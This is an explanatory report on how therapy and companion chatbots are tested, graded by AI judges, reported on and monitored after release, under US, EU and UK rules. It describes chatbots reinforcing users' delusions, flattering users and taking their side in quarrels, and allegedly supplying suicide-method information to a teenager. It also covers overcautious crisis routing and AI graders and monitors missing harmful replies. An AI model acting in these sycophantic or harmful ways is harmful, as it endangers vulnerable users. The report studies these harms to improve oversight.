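A benchmark is most useful to a regulator if chatbots with higher scores also help patients more or harm fewer of them. None of the tests by Suhas et al., Nepal et al. and Szoke et al. involved patients, so they can't establish this. Researchers could test the link by randomly assigning patients to chatbots with different benchmark scores. With ten chatbots, the correlation between scores and patient outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. Comparing results from existing trials wouldn't work well, since those trials used different control groups.

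Researchers have to check results from simulated patients against real people before relying on them, because a simulated user's score is a language model's prediction of how a person would feel. Suhas and colleagues cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which 34.4 percent of simulated conversations with popular character-based chatbots led to psychological deterioration, on measures that included the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Trials of generative chatbots have instead found a small average improvement in depression. Both results could be right, since the products and users differed.

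Failing a benchmark is more informative than passing one. A chatbot that mistakes a user's memory for a current emergency has a fault that its developer should fix, whatever its average effect on patients. Simulations are also good at finding rare faults. The $3/n$ rule for rare harms applies to replies as well as people, so if three million simulated replies include no encouragement of self-harm, the true rate is probably below one in a million. If the grader misses a quarter of such replies, the developer needs about four million simulated replies to support the same conclusion. The estimate holds only for conversations like those in the simulation, but real users will raise things the testers didn't think of.

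### How independent are AI graders?

Under the principles in the FDA's paper, graders, including AI graders, should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. The study by Suhas and colleagues would not fully meet that standard, because its AI judges came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each company also had a model in the test. The researchers checked for favoritism and found none on average. The judges from Google and OpenAI scored their own company's model more harshly, and all three judges ranked Anthropic's Sonnet first.

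Disagreement between the judges was a bigger problem. On therapeutic appropriateness, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90 to the same set of replies. A company could pass or fail depending on which grader it used. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

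A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The judges' kappa was 0.87 on whether a reply acknowledged distress, the criterion that requires the least clinical judgment. It was 0.27 on whether the reply was therapeutically appropriate and about zero on whether it avoided false reassurance.

Graders can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose three AI graders each miss 26 percent of harmful replies, as ASTRA did with bad responses to self-harm. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss about 2 percent of harmful replies ($0.26^3$). If they learned from similar text and make the same errors, all three could miss the same 26 percent. Choosing graders from different companies doesn't guarantee unrelated errors, so developers need clinicians to check a sample that includes replies the AI graders approved.

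AI graders have agreed closely with human raters in some checks. On VERA-MH, a benchmark for how chatbots handle suicide risk, an AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, while inter-rater reliability among the clinicians was 0.77. Nepal and colleagues compared their AI coder with one human rater on 100 replies and found 91 percent agreement on the measures they kept. These results support using AI graders for questions that clinicians can answer consistently, but not for questions where experts disagree about what good therapy is.

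### Changes in belief that no single reply reveals

Most benchmarks test for wrong answers, but a chatbot can change a person's beliefs without giving one. Suppose a woman complains about her sister to a chatbot every evening. The chatbot is kind, keeps to its role and never says anything false, but it nearly always asks about the sister's faults. Three months later, she has stopped calling her sister. A grader who read the replies one at a time might approve all of them.

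The FDA's ten proposed elements include coercive language and drift over long conversations, which might catch an extreme case. But as Innolitics describes them, none measures users' beliefs before and after use. The risk grid could also miss changes in belief, because it is based on the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, and here no particular output is incorrect.

A benchmark could still detect the chatbot's bias. Testers could describe the same quarrel twice, once from each sister's point of view, and see whose side the chatbot takes. If it usually agrees with whoever is talking, its judgment depends more on the speaker than on the facts. Finding a slight bias takes many runs. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a chatbot that sides with the speaker 55 percent of the time would be hard to distinguish from an even-handed one. With 10,000 runs,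 the margin is about 1 point.

This would show how the chatbot behaves, but not how much it changes people. Having a language model play the woman wouldn't help much, because how much its opinion changed would depend on how the developer had trained it. Researchers would have to ask real users about their beliefs and relationships before and after several weeks of use, and compare them with people who used a less biased version. A developer could run the two-sided test on every new version and repeat the slower human study when the bias increased.

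## Reports of harm

Trials and benchmarks mostly find the harms that researchers thought to test for. Other harms emerge after release, when a user, relative or clinician notices a problem and tells someone. For medical devices, the law specifies who must report it, to whom and how soon. Makers of wellness apps and general-purpose chatbots mostly have no such duty, so the public has learned about these products' possible harms through psychiatrists, journalists and lawsuits.

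### Who must report in the United States

The US rules are in Part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities", such as hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out their duties:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
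| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Some malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

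*Medical Device Reporting* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. A suicide attempt that requires emergency care will often qualify, but a month of severe anxiety probably won't, even if the patient has to stop working. Psychotic episodes are harder to classify, because clinicians may disagree about whether an episode endangered the patient's life or would have caused lasting damage without treatment.

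A malfunction is a failure to meet the product's specifications or otherwise "perform as intended". Manufacturers have to report one only if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it recurred. A therapy chatbot that encouraged a suicidal user to kill himself would clearly have malfunctioned. But a chatbot that spent weeks agreeing with a user's suspicions about her neighbors might be working as its developer intended. If she were then seriously injured, the manufacturer would still have to consider reporting it, because the rules count poor design and user error as possible causes. Without an injury, the manufacturer would probably have nothing to report.

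A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury if its device "may have been a factor" in it, and the report is not evidence that the device was to blame. The reporting deadline starts to run when any employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. This rule fits chatbots poorly. A stored conversation may contain clear signs of a suicide attempt, but if no employee has read it, the company can argue that it was unaware. A company whose staff review risky conversations will therefore learn of, and have to report, more events than a company that reviews none.

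Manufacturers must also evaluate every complaint about a device's safety or effectiveness, including complaints made electronically. A user who types "talking to you is making me worse" has arguably made such a complaint, although the rules were written before people could complain to the product itself.

Many of the clinicians most likely to notice psychological harm have no duty to report it. An outpatient clinic that treats substance abuse is a user facility, so it must report serious injuries if it offers reSET, the addiction program. The private offices of doctors and other health professionals, school nurses' offices and employee health units are not user facilities. If a patient gets worse while using an app, a psychologist in private practice may report it voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch program, as may patients and relatives.

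The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, and has long published them in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026, the agency launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates and planned to add device reports by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) predicts that the new system will make device reports easier to search and compare, but notes that it doesn't change reporting duties.

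### Deadlines in the EU and Britain

In the European Union, a device manufacturer normally has 15 days to report a serious incident. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) shortens this to 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and to two days for a serious threat to public health. The EU definition of a serious incident includes a temporary serious deterioration in health, so a psychotic episode from which the patient fully recovers fits the EU rules more easily than the US ones.

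Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, normally within 15 days, or 10 days for a death. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 will add little for therapy chatbots that are medical devices. Their makers will report harm to health under the device rules, and the AI Act will require separate reports only when an incident breaches legal protections for fundamental rights. Most wellness chatbots are unlikely to count as high-risk, so the duty probably won't apply to them.

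The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. A suicide linked to a general-purpose chatbot could fall under this duty, but the developer would be the first to judge whether its model had led to the death.

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been more specific about psychological harm. Stricter reporting rules for device makers took effect in England, Wales and Scotland in June 2025. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) says the agency's updated guidance includes therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions among its examples of serious incidents. By contrast, *Therapeutic Evaluation and Utilization Analysis of Mental Health Prescription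 Digital Therapeutics* finds that the FDA has no clear guidance on less severe adverse events.

Patients and clinicians in Britain can also report harm through the Yellow Card scheme, which the MHRA runs for medicines and devices. In *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*, the counselling body NCPS directs people to the scheme if a regulated product causes harm or distress, and warns that products sold for wellbeing may not have been through the same checks.

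Few people seem likely to use the Yellow Card scheme to report harm from an app. For *Digital Mental Health Technology*, a study for the MHRA, Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025) held focus groups and interviews with 200 people, including 131 adults who used or might use digital mental health products. Few users had heard of Yellow Card, and none of the participants, including the health professionals, thought of it unprompted as the place to report harm from an app. Most users said they wouldn't report harm even if they recognized it, because they didn't know how, doubted that it would change anything, or expected to find it too hard while struggling with their mental health. However, they would probably tell a clinician who had recommended the product.

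People also have little personal reason to report to Yellow Card, because a report doesn't lead to treatment, compensation or an apology. Humphreys and colleagues compare making a report to giving blood.

### What the device reports show

Very few reports concern digital therapeutics. Lakhan (2025), in *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics*, searched MAUDE for 13 prescription programs, the oldest of which the FDA had authorized in 2017. By the end of April 2025, the database held two reports about them. In one, a 35-year-old woman with a seizure disorder had seizures, muscle rigidity and anxiety after using Somryst, an insomnia program whose label warns against use by people with her condition. In the other, a user of EndeavorRx, the attention deficit program, said it didn't work.

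Lakhan works for Click Therapeutics, which makes two of the 13 programs, but does not treat the low count as proof of safety. Some of the programs were new and may have had few users. People may also not realize that they can report a program that bored them or made them anxious. In the trial of Motivista, the schizophrenia app, seven of 228 users reported suicidal thoughts or behavior within 16 weeks. Most such events may be unrelated to the app, in which case nobody has to report them, but they happen to far more users than two reports in over seven years would suggest.

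Other AI devices have more reports, but these are hard to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five products accounted for over 98 percent of the reports, and most reports concerned either a laboratory system that identifies microbes or a blood glucose monitor. About 91 percent described malfunctions, compared with 77 percent for devices without AI. Two reports recorded deaths, but according to those reports, neither death was related to the device.

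The 943 reports lacked much of the information an investigator would need. None included the location of the event, 32 percent had no date, and 73 percent omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional. Babic and colleagues also argue that "malfunction" poorly describes how AI tends to fail. A model may perform well overall but badly for one group of patients, or become less accurate as its users change, without anything breaking. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16 percent of the reports described actual harm.

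None of these figures is a rate of harm. The number of reports a product receives depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{users} \times \text{rate of harm} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose two chatbots each have a million users. The first seriously harms one user in 10,000, and people report 20 percent of those cases, so regulators receive 20 reports. The second harms four in 10,000, but people report only 2 percent of cases, so regulators receive eight. The second chatbot looks safer even though it seriously harms four times as many users. Babic and colleagues likewise suggest that the makers of the two products with the most reports may simply have been more diligent about reporting.

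The FDA acknowledges that the reports it receives can't, on their own, establish how often an event happens or what caused it. They are more useful for finding a specific, recognizable failure. If three people independently report that an app froze when they pressed the emergency button, the manufacturer has reason to investigate, however many people use the app.

### Evidence from clinics and the press

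Psychiatrists have published some of the most detailed accounts of harm involving chatbots. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) cite press reports of suicide, attempted homicide and delusions in which chatbot use seemed to drive harmful thinking. Two of them had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British clinics. The group proposes that a chatbot echoes a user's suspicions, which strengthens them, and that the stronger suspicions then shape the chatbot's later replies.

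To test part of this idea, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Over 300 simulated conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. The simulation supports the claim about how the model responds, but it can't show that people's beliefs change in the same way. They also say that it is hard to infer causation from the individual cases.

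In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published the case of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never had psychosis or mania before. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication, but became psychotic again three months later.

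When doctors suspect a drug reaction, they often check whether the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient restarted it. That test is inconclusive here because, before her relapse, the woman had stopped her antipsychotics, restarted prescription stimulants and continued her heavy use of chatbots, any of which could have contributed. The logs are still better evidence than doctors have in most drug cases, because they record the product's exact messages to her and when she received them.

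Journalists have also relied on chat logs. In August 2025, the New York Times described a Canadian man who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and the chatbot reassured him that he wasn't. The transcript is strong evidence that ChatGPT supported a false belief. But the cases that reach a newspaper tend to be extreme ones in which somebody kept the logs and shared them, so they can't show how common the problem is.

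### Garcia and Raine

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have received the most attention. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, its founders, and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of talking with the service's characters. She alleged that the company had designed a dangerous product that made children emotionally dependent on it, and that characters had presented themselves to her son as a lover and a therapist.

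In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. When deciding whether claims can proceed, a court assumes that the allegations are true and considers only whether the law would offer a remedy. The ruling was therefore important for the liability of chatbot companies, but it did not establish why the boy died. Bockting and colleagues say only that engaging design and inadequate safeguards "may have contributed". In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, which would end the case without a finding on cause.

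Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16, after using ChatGPT first for schoolwork and later to talk about his distress. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

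In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safeguards in breach of OpenAI's terms, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The parties do not dispute his use of ChatGPT or many of the messages. Around the time of the suit, OpenAI had also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The cause of his death was still in dispute, and no jury had heard the case when OpenAI filed its response.

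The two sides' figures are compatible. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous replies in the same months, so a count of crisis referrals is poor evidence of safety. The flagged messages also raise the question, which the device rules leave open, of whether a company is "aware" of a danger that its software has detected but no employee has seen.

A lawsuit can produce evidence that a regulator without reporting powers would not obtain, because a court can order a company to hand over transcripts and internal documents. But litigation takes years, and the parties choose what to emphasize. A case also concerns one person, so a verdict against a company would not show how many other users it had harmed.

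### Harm without a single harmful reply

*Governance-ready AI in mental health* (Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between two types of harm. Some harm comes from one identifiable failure, such as giving dangerous information to someone who has just disclosed a plan for suicide. Other harm accumulates over weeks. In the paper's example, a user consults a chatbot before every decision, calls it the only one who understands, and keeps putting off contact with a clinician, yet a reviewer might find nothing wrong in any single conversation.

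Gradual harm is hard to define and even harder to attribute to a chatbot. If a company had to report every user whose depression got worse, its reports would include people the chatbot hadn't harmed, because depression fluctuates and people are probably more likely to turn to a chatbot when they are already deteriorating. Some effective treatments, such as exposure to traumatic memories, also cause temporary distress. A usable definition of harm might require a rise of at least five points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire that lasted two weeks. Many people would meet that definition without using a chatbot, so the company would need a comparison group to know whether its product had increased the number who did.

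Dependence is harder to define because frequent use can be a sign of benefit. Someone with severe insomnia may talk to a chatbot every night because it helps. Better signs of harm would be failed attempts to cut down, distress when the service is unavailable, and giving up friends or treatment. A company can't reliably see most of these in its usage records, and users may not regard them as harm.

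Clinicians can recognize a strengthened delusion, but the early stages of a delusion can also cause heavy chatbot use. Someone developing mania may sleep little, feel close to a great discovery and talk to a chatbot about it all night. The chatbot may then worsen the symptoms, but clinicians can't tell from the timing alone whether it did. Chat logs from before the first symptoms would help, as would comparisons with similar patients whose chatbot challenged their ideas.

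Delayed care leaves the least evidence because it consists of appointments that never took place. Kai reduced students' intention to seek traditional therapy, but the researchers who tested it detected this only because they had asked every group about that intention, and no single user could have reported the effect.

Even a large number of reported deaths is hard to interpret. In the United States, about 14 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had ten million users with that average risk, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it shortly before. Fifty reports of such deaths could therefore reflect coincidence or a serious defect, and investigators would have to read the conversations to find out which.

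### What studies record as adverse events

Research trials should detect harm better than public reporting does, because staff can ask every participant the same questions. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from 11 countries. None defined what would count as an adverse event, and only two had a formal process for monitoring such events.

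Researchers testing a generative version of Woebot recorded four unwanted chatbot behaviors, including a message that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm. In the trial of Therabot, staff stepped in 13 times to correct replies such as inappropriate medical advice. These records are useful, but they mostly cover the chatbots' mistakes. A bad reply may harm nobody, and a participant may become much worse after a series of acceptable replies. Studies therefore need to record chatbot errors and changes in participants' health separately.

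Most of the other studies had no systematic way of finding harm. In one, a chatbot called HopeBot responded to simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. Because so few studies looked for harm, Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that crises and safety failures most likely went undetected.

The problem extends beyond generative AI. The MHRA cites a review in which only 26 percent of trials of digital mental health products mentioned adverse events in their main results. Even when trials record these events, the causes can still be unclear. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 reports from 18 evaluations of digital tools for people with psychosis. The trial teams had judged 29 of these events, about 5 percent, to be related to the tool or the trial procedures. For nearly 10 percent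 of the reports, the reviewers couldn't determine what had happened to the participant.

That 5 percent figure depends on the judgment of the people running the trials, and in the Motivista trial the investigator and the company disagreed about such a judgment. Comparing all events between randomized groups avoids relying on these judgments, but it requires large trials and the same definition of an adverse event in every group.

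### A public register of chatbot harm

Bockting and colleagues propose a public register where health professionals, users and relatives could report adverse events involving chatbots, as they can for drugs. Its main attraction is that it would accept reports whether or not the product was a medical device, since most people who seek emotional support from AI use products that medical device rules don't cover. The register could also bring together cases that psychiatrists, reporters and lawyers now learn of separately.

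Critics could fairly object that a register would present anecdotes as data. Reports would probably surge after a well-publicized lawsuit, even if the product hadn't changed. The most popular chatbot would have the most reports simply because it had the most users. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns medical device companies that the FDA's more searchable database may encourage outsiders, including plaintiffs' lawyers, to take reports out of context, and a chatbot register would carry the same risk. A register might also discourage companies from inviting complaints, because a company that did so would look worse than one that hid its complaint form.

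These objections are good reasons not to rank chatbots by number of reports. They are weaker reasons not to have a register, since its purpose would be to find problems to investigate. A cluster of reports that began the week after a model update would be worth examining even without an exact count of users.

A more serious doubt is whether people would use a register. The British participants who wouldn't report harm to Yellow Card might not report it to a new body either. They did favor having apps explain how to report harm at sign-up, ask users from time to time whether the app was causing problems, and offer a link to the regulator after a strongly negative answer. They also wanted a single channel for praise and complaints. The company would then control the route to the regulator, so a register would also need a way for people to report directly.

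A report would be much more useful if it included the name and version of the product, the dates of use, any other treatment and, with the user's permission, the relevant conversations. Software could fill in the version and dates automatically, which would avoid some of the gaps that Babic and colleagues found. Conversations are harder to handle because they may contain intimate details about the user and about relatives who never agreed to share them. The register could keep transcripts confidential and publish only a short summary, but outsiders would then have to trust its staff to describe them fairly.

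Even a well-run register would mostly record sudden failures. Someone who has gradually stopped seeing friends may not think of this as an event to report, or may be grateful to the chatbot. Relatives might notice the change but often don't know that the person is using a chatbot. Balcombe and colleagues therefore recommend incident reports for single failures and repeated clinical assessment for harm that accumulates over time.

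### One suicide attempt, three products

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every night for six weeks about her low mood. In the sixth week, she writes that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot replies sympathetically and asks about her day, but it doesn't ask about suicide or mention a crisis line. Four days later, she attempts suicide, and emergency treatment saves her life. Her sister finds the conversation on her phone.

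If the chatbot were an FDA-cleared device, the sister could write to the manufacturer. Because the injury was life-threatening and the missed warning may have contributed to it, the manufacturer would have to report it to the FDA within 30 calendar days of an employee reading her message. If managers found that a recent update had disabled crisis detection and needed an urgent fix to protect other users, they would have five working days to report. Hospital staff who learned of the chatbot and suspected that it had contributed to the injury would have to tell the manufacturer within 10 working days. The woman's psychologist, who is in private practice, would have no duty to tell anyone. In the EU, the manufacturer would have 10 days to report the deterioration if it was unanticipated.

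The FDA would still not hear of the attempt if the sister told nobody, the hospital never asked about apps and no employee read the conversation.

If the same chatbot were a wellness app, its maker would not have to report the attempt to the FDA. In practice, the same would be true if it were a device under enforcement discretion. The sister could still send the FDA a voluntary report, which might appear in the public database. Lakhan's search initially found two reports on products that were not cleared prescription programs. But the maker would have no duty to investigate or add what it knew, and it might hesitate to file a device report because doing so would imply that its app was a device. California's annual report on companion chatbots wouldn't include the attempt either, because it counts crisis referrals and this chatbot made none.

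If the chatbot were a general-purpose one, the sister could write to the company through its help form, and the company could decide what to do with her message. If the attempt happened in the EU and the model was among the most powerful, the developer might have to report it to the AI Office, but only if it accepted that the model had played a part. Otherwise, the case would become public only if a psychiatrist wrote it up, a journalist reported it or the family sued. The company would have the conversation, which a device maker would have had to examine, and any similar ones from other users, but it could choose whether to look for a pattern.

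## Monitoring systems after release

Harm reports depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. Companies can learn more by looking for problems themselves, because they store the conversations and know how many people took part and when they last changed the model.

### What monitoring adds to harm reports

The most basic addition to report data is a count of users. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports about a chatbot in March and 60 in June. If the chatbot's users doubled from one million to two million over those months, the rate of reports fell from 4 to 3 per 100,000 users, so the rise in reports would not show that the product was getting worse.

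Regular counting also shows how much a number normally varies. If clinicians check a sample of the same size every week and find about 20 dangerous replies on average, chance alone will usually keep the count between 11 and 29. A count of 40 in the week after a model update would be unlikely to result from chance alone.

A rise in bad replies after an update could still have another cause. For example, more students may have been in distress because they were sitting exams that week. The company can check by running the same test conversations on the chatbot every night, since a lasting change in those replies can't come from the users. Innolitics, a consultancy, suggested nightly tests to the FDA in 2024 as a way to catch a cloud provider that changes its model without telling the device maker. The company must also keep using the same software to detect bad replies, or rescore old conversations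 with the new version. Otherwise a more sensitive detector will find more bad replies even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

### Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grow Therapy monitors the coaching chatbot it offers clients for use between therapy sessions. The company connects US patients with more than 25,000 clinicians. Clients had 352,649 conversations with the chatbot over about ten months.

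The company has clinicians write the chatbot's instructions and tests before release, but decided against having them review every reply. Even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about 30 minutes, so a clinician reading hundreds of harmless conversations may miss the dangerous one. During each conversation, a separate language model checks the client's messages for signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis, partner violence and medical emergencies. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Another model later scores every conversation. Clinicians review a selection, giving priority to safety events, sampling low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and adding some unflagged ones at random.

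The reviewers found two faults that matter for any therapy or coaching chatbot. The safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted the system's thresholds. The chatbot was also taking clients' side in quarrels with other people. Part of the cause was its memory, which accumulated the client's version of events over many turns until the chatbot mirrored the client's feelings. Engineers shortened the memory, and the chatbot's scores for avoiding sycophancy improved. This second fault is good evidence that monitoring finds problems, because a benchmark that grades single replies could easily have missed it.

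The evidence that the chatbot helps people is much weaker. A language model classified clients' language as more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9 percent of conversations, and as expressing more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9 percent. People often start such a conversation at a low point and finish it politely, so any friendly listener might get a similar result. A chatbot that wrongly agreed with a client about a friend might score higher. The paper has no comparison group, symptom scores or count of safety events. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

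Its figures on selecting conversations for review also need care. Clinicians confirmed low quality in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. That makes reviewing more efficient, but it doesn't mean that the scoring model finds most of the poor conversations. If it flagged 10 percent of all conversations, it would catch only about 31 percent of the poor ones:

$$\frac{4\times0.10}{4\times0.10+1\times0.90}\approx0.31$$

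The rest would be in the unflagged pile, which is why the random sample is important.

### Company figures and surveys of use

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. About 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

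OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent is a weekly share, which is hard to compare with yearly survey results. If the same people talk about suicide plans every week, the yearly share is also 0.15 percent. If they are different people each week, it is 52 times as high, or 7.8 percent. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with ChatGPT users having a much lower risk than other people or a much higher one. It also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse, since people may turn to it because they are already in distress.

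OpenAI reported at the same time that an update had cut by 65 to 80 percent the replies that fell short of its standards for these conversations. This is useful evidence about the model's behavior, but OpenAI wrote the standards, and replies that meet them may not lead to better outcomes for users.

Outside researchers can study public collections of chatbot logs, as a 2026 study of mental health conversations in JAMA Network Open did. These researchers don't have to rely on a company's own counts, and others can check their work. But people who let strangers read their conversations may avoid the most painful subjects, and the logs don't show what users do after a conversation ends.

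Surveys can include people whose conversations have not been published. Their results vary partly because they question different groups. In a poll of US adults cited by Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, 16 percent had used AI for mental health advice. Among people who already use language models, the share was nearly a quarter in a study that researcher William Agnew described to the FDA's advisers, according to MedTech Dive. Scult and colleagues cite evidence that almost half of people with mental health conditions have used chatbots for psychological support, though the main survey behind that figure recruited people who already used language models. These surveys show that such use is common, but they are a poor guide to how many people depend on a chatbot, because they usually count somebody who asked one question about sleep the same as somebody who talks to a chatbot every night.

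### Screening a million users

To help users at risk, a company has to identify them, which is harder than estimating how many there are. Suppose 0.15 percent of a million users are at risk, and a detector flags 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At risk** | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
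| **Not at risk** | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| **Total** | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 11,300 people, of whom only 12 percent are at risk. As with the safety monitor ASTRA, most flags are false because real cases are rare. Specificity would have to rise to about 99.87 percent for half of the flags to be correct.

Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on how the company responds to a flag. Showing a crisis line to 9,985 people who don't need it would do little harm, although it may annoy them or interrupt a useful exercise. Calling the police to their homes would be indefensible. Having clinicians read the flagged conversations falls between these. At five minutes per conversation, it would take about 945 hours, or nearly 24 people working full time for a week.

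A second check can remove many of the false flags. Suppose a slower model rereads the flagged conversations and keeps 80 percent of the true cases and 5 percent of the false ones. The remaining flags cover 1,080 people at risk and about 500 who aren't, so 68 percent are correct. But the two checks together miss 420 of the 1,500 people at risk, compared with 150 with the first check alone. These figures also depend on the optimistic assumption that the two models make unrelated mistakes.

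The same problem affects published rates. In this example, the detector flags 1.13 percent of users, more than seven times the true share. A company can correct for false alarms with

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1},$$

but the answer is very sensitive to the detector's measured accuracy. If the company believed the specificity was 98.9 percent instead of 99, it would estimate that only 0.04 percent of users were at risk, about a quarter of the real number. OpenAI warned of this when it published its figures, noting that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably. A regulator that relies on company rates would therefore need to know how the company tested its detector, and on whom.

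### Why monitoring needs a comparison group

A large number of users can't replace a control group. Suppose 10,000 people improve by an average of four points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire after four weeks with a therapy chatbot. Much of that could be natural recovery, since the waitlist group in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points over the same period. People who feel worse may also stop answering the questionnaire. A larger sample corrects neither problem.

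Companies can create comparison groups more cheaply than researchers can. Grow Therapy already tests new chatbot instructions by giving some clients the new version and others the current one, then comparing quality, safety, mood and progress toward goals. If a company assigns clients at random, such a test gives good evidence of which version is better, but it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot, because every client in the test has one.

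Companies with large products could use these tests to detect rare harms that even a good trial before release would miss. If 0.15 percent of users on the old version show signs of suicidal planning, and an update doubles that share, a company would need about 16,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. No trial of a therapy chatbot has been close to that size, but a popular chatbot has that many users within minutes.

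Monitoring a chatbot's conversations captures only what people type. Somebody who stops using the chatbot may have recovered, switched to another product or died. To find out which, the company would have to contact people who left or link its data to health records, and it needs their permission to do either. Monitoring also reduces privacy. At Grow Therapy, only designated quality staff and the client's own clinician may read conversations, but some people will say less if they know that anybody might read what they write.

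### Ordered studies and planned changes

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to conduct postmarket surveillance of certain class II and class III devices. The grounds most relevant to chatbots are that a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, or that the agency expects significant use in children. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and begin surveillance within 15 months. The FDA can usually require up to three years of surveillance, or longer for devices used in children.

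An authorized therapy chatbot could meet the first of those grounds, since a missed suicidal crisis can be fatal. The FDA could also use the order to require what ordinary monitoring leaves out, such as a comparison group or follow-up of people who quit. The timetable fits less well because a company might replace its model several times in 15 months, and a study of the version that prompted the order could begin after people have stopped using it. A useful order would have to cover successive versions. The FDA also can't issue such an order for a product that isn't a medical device.

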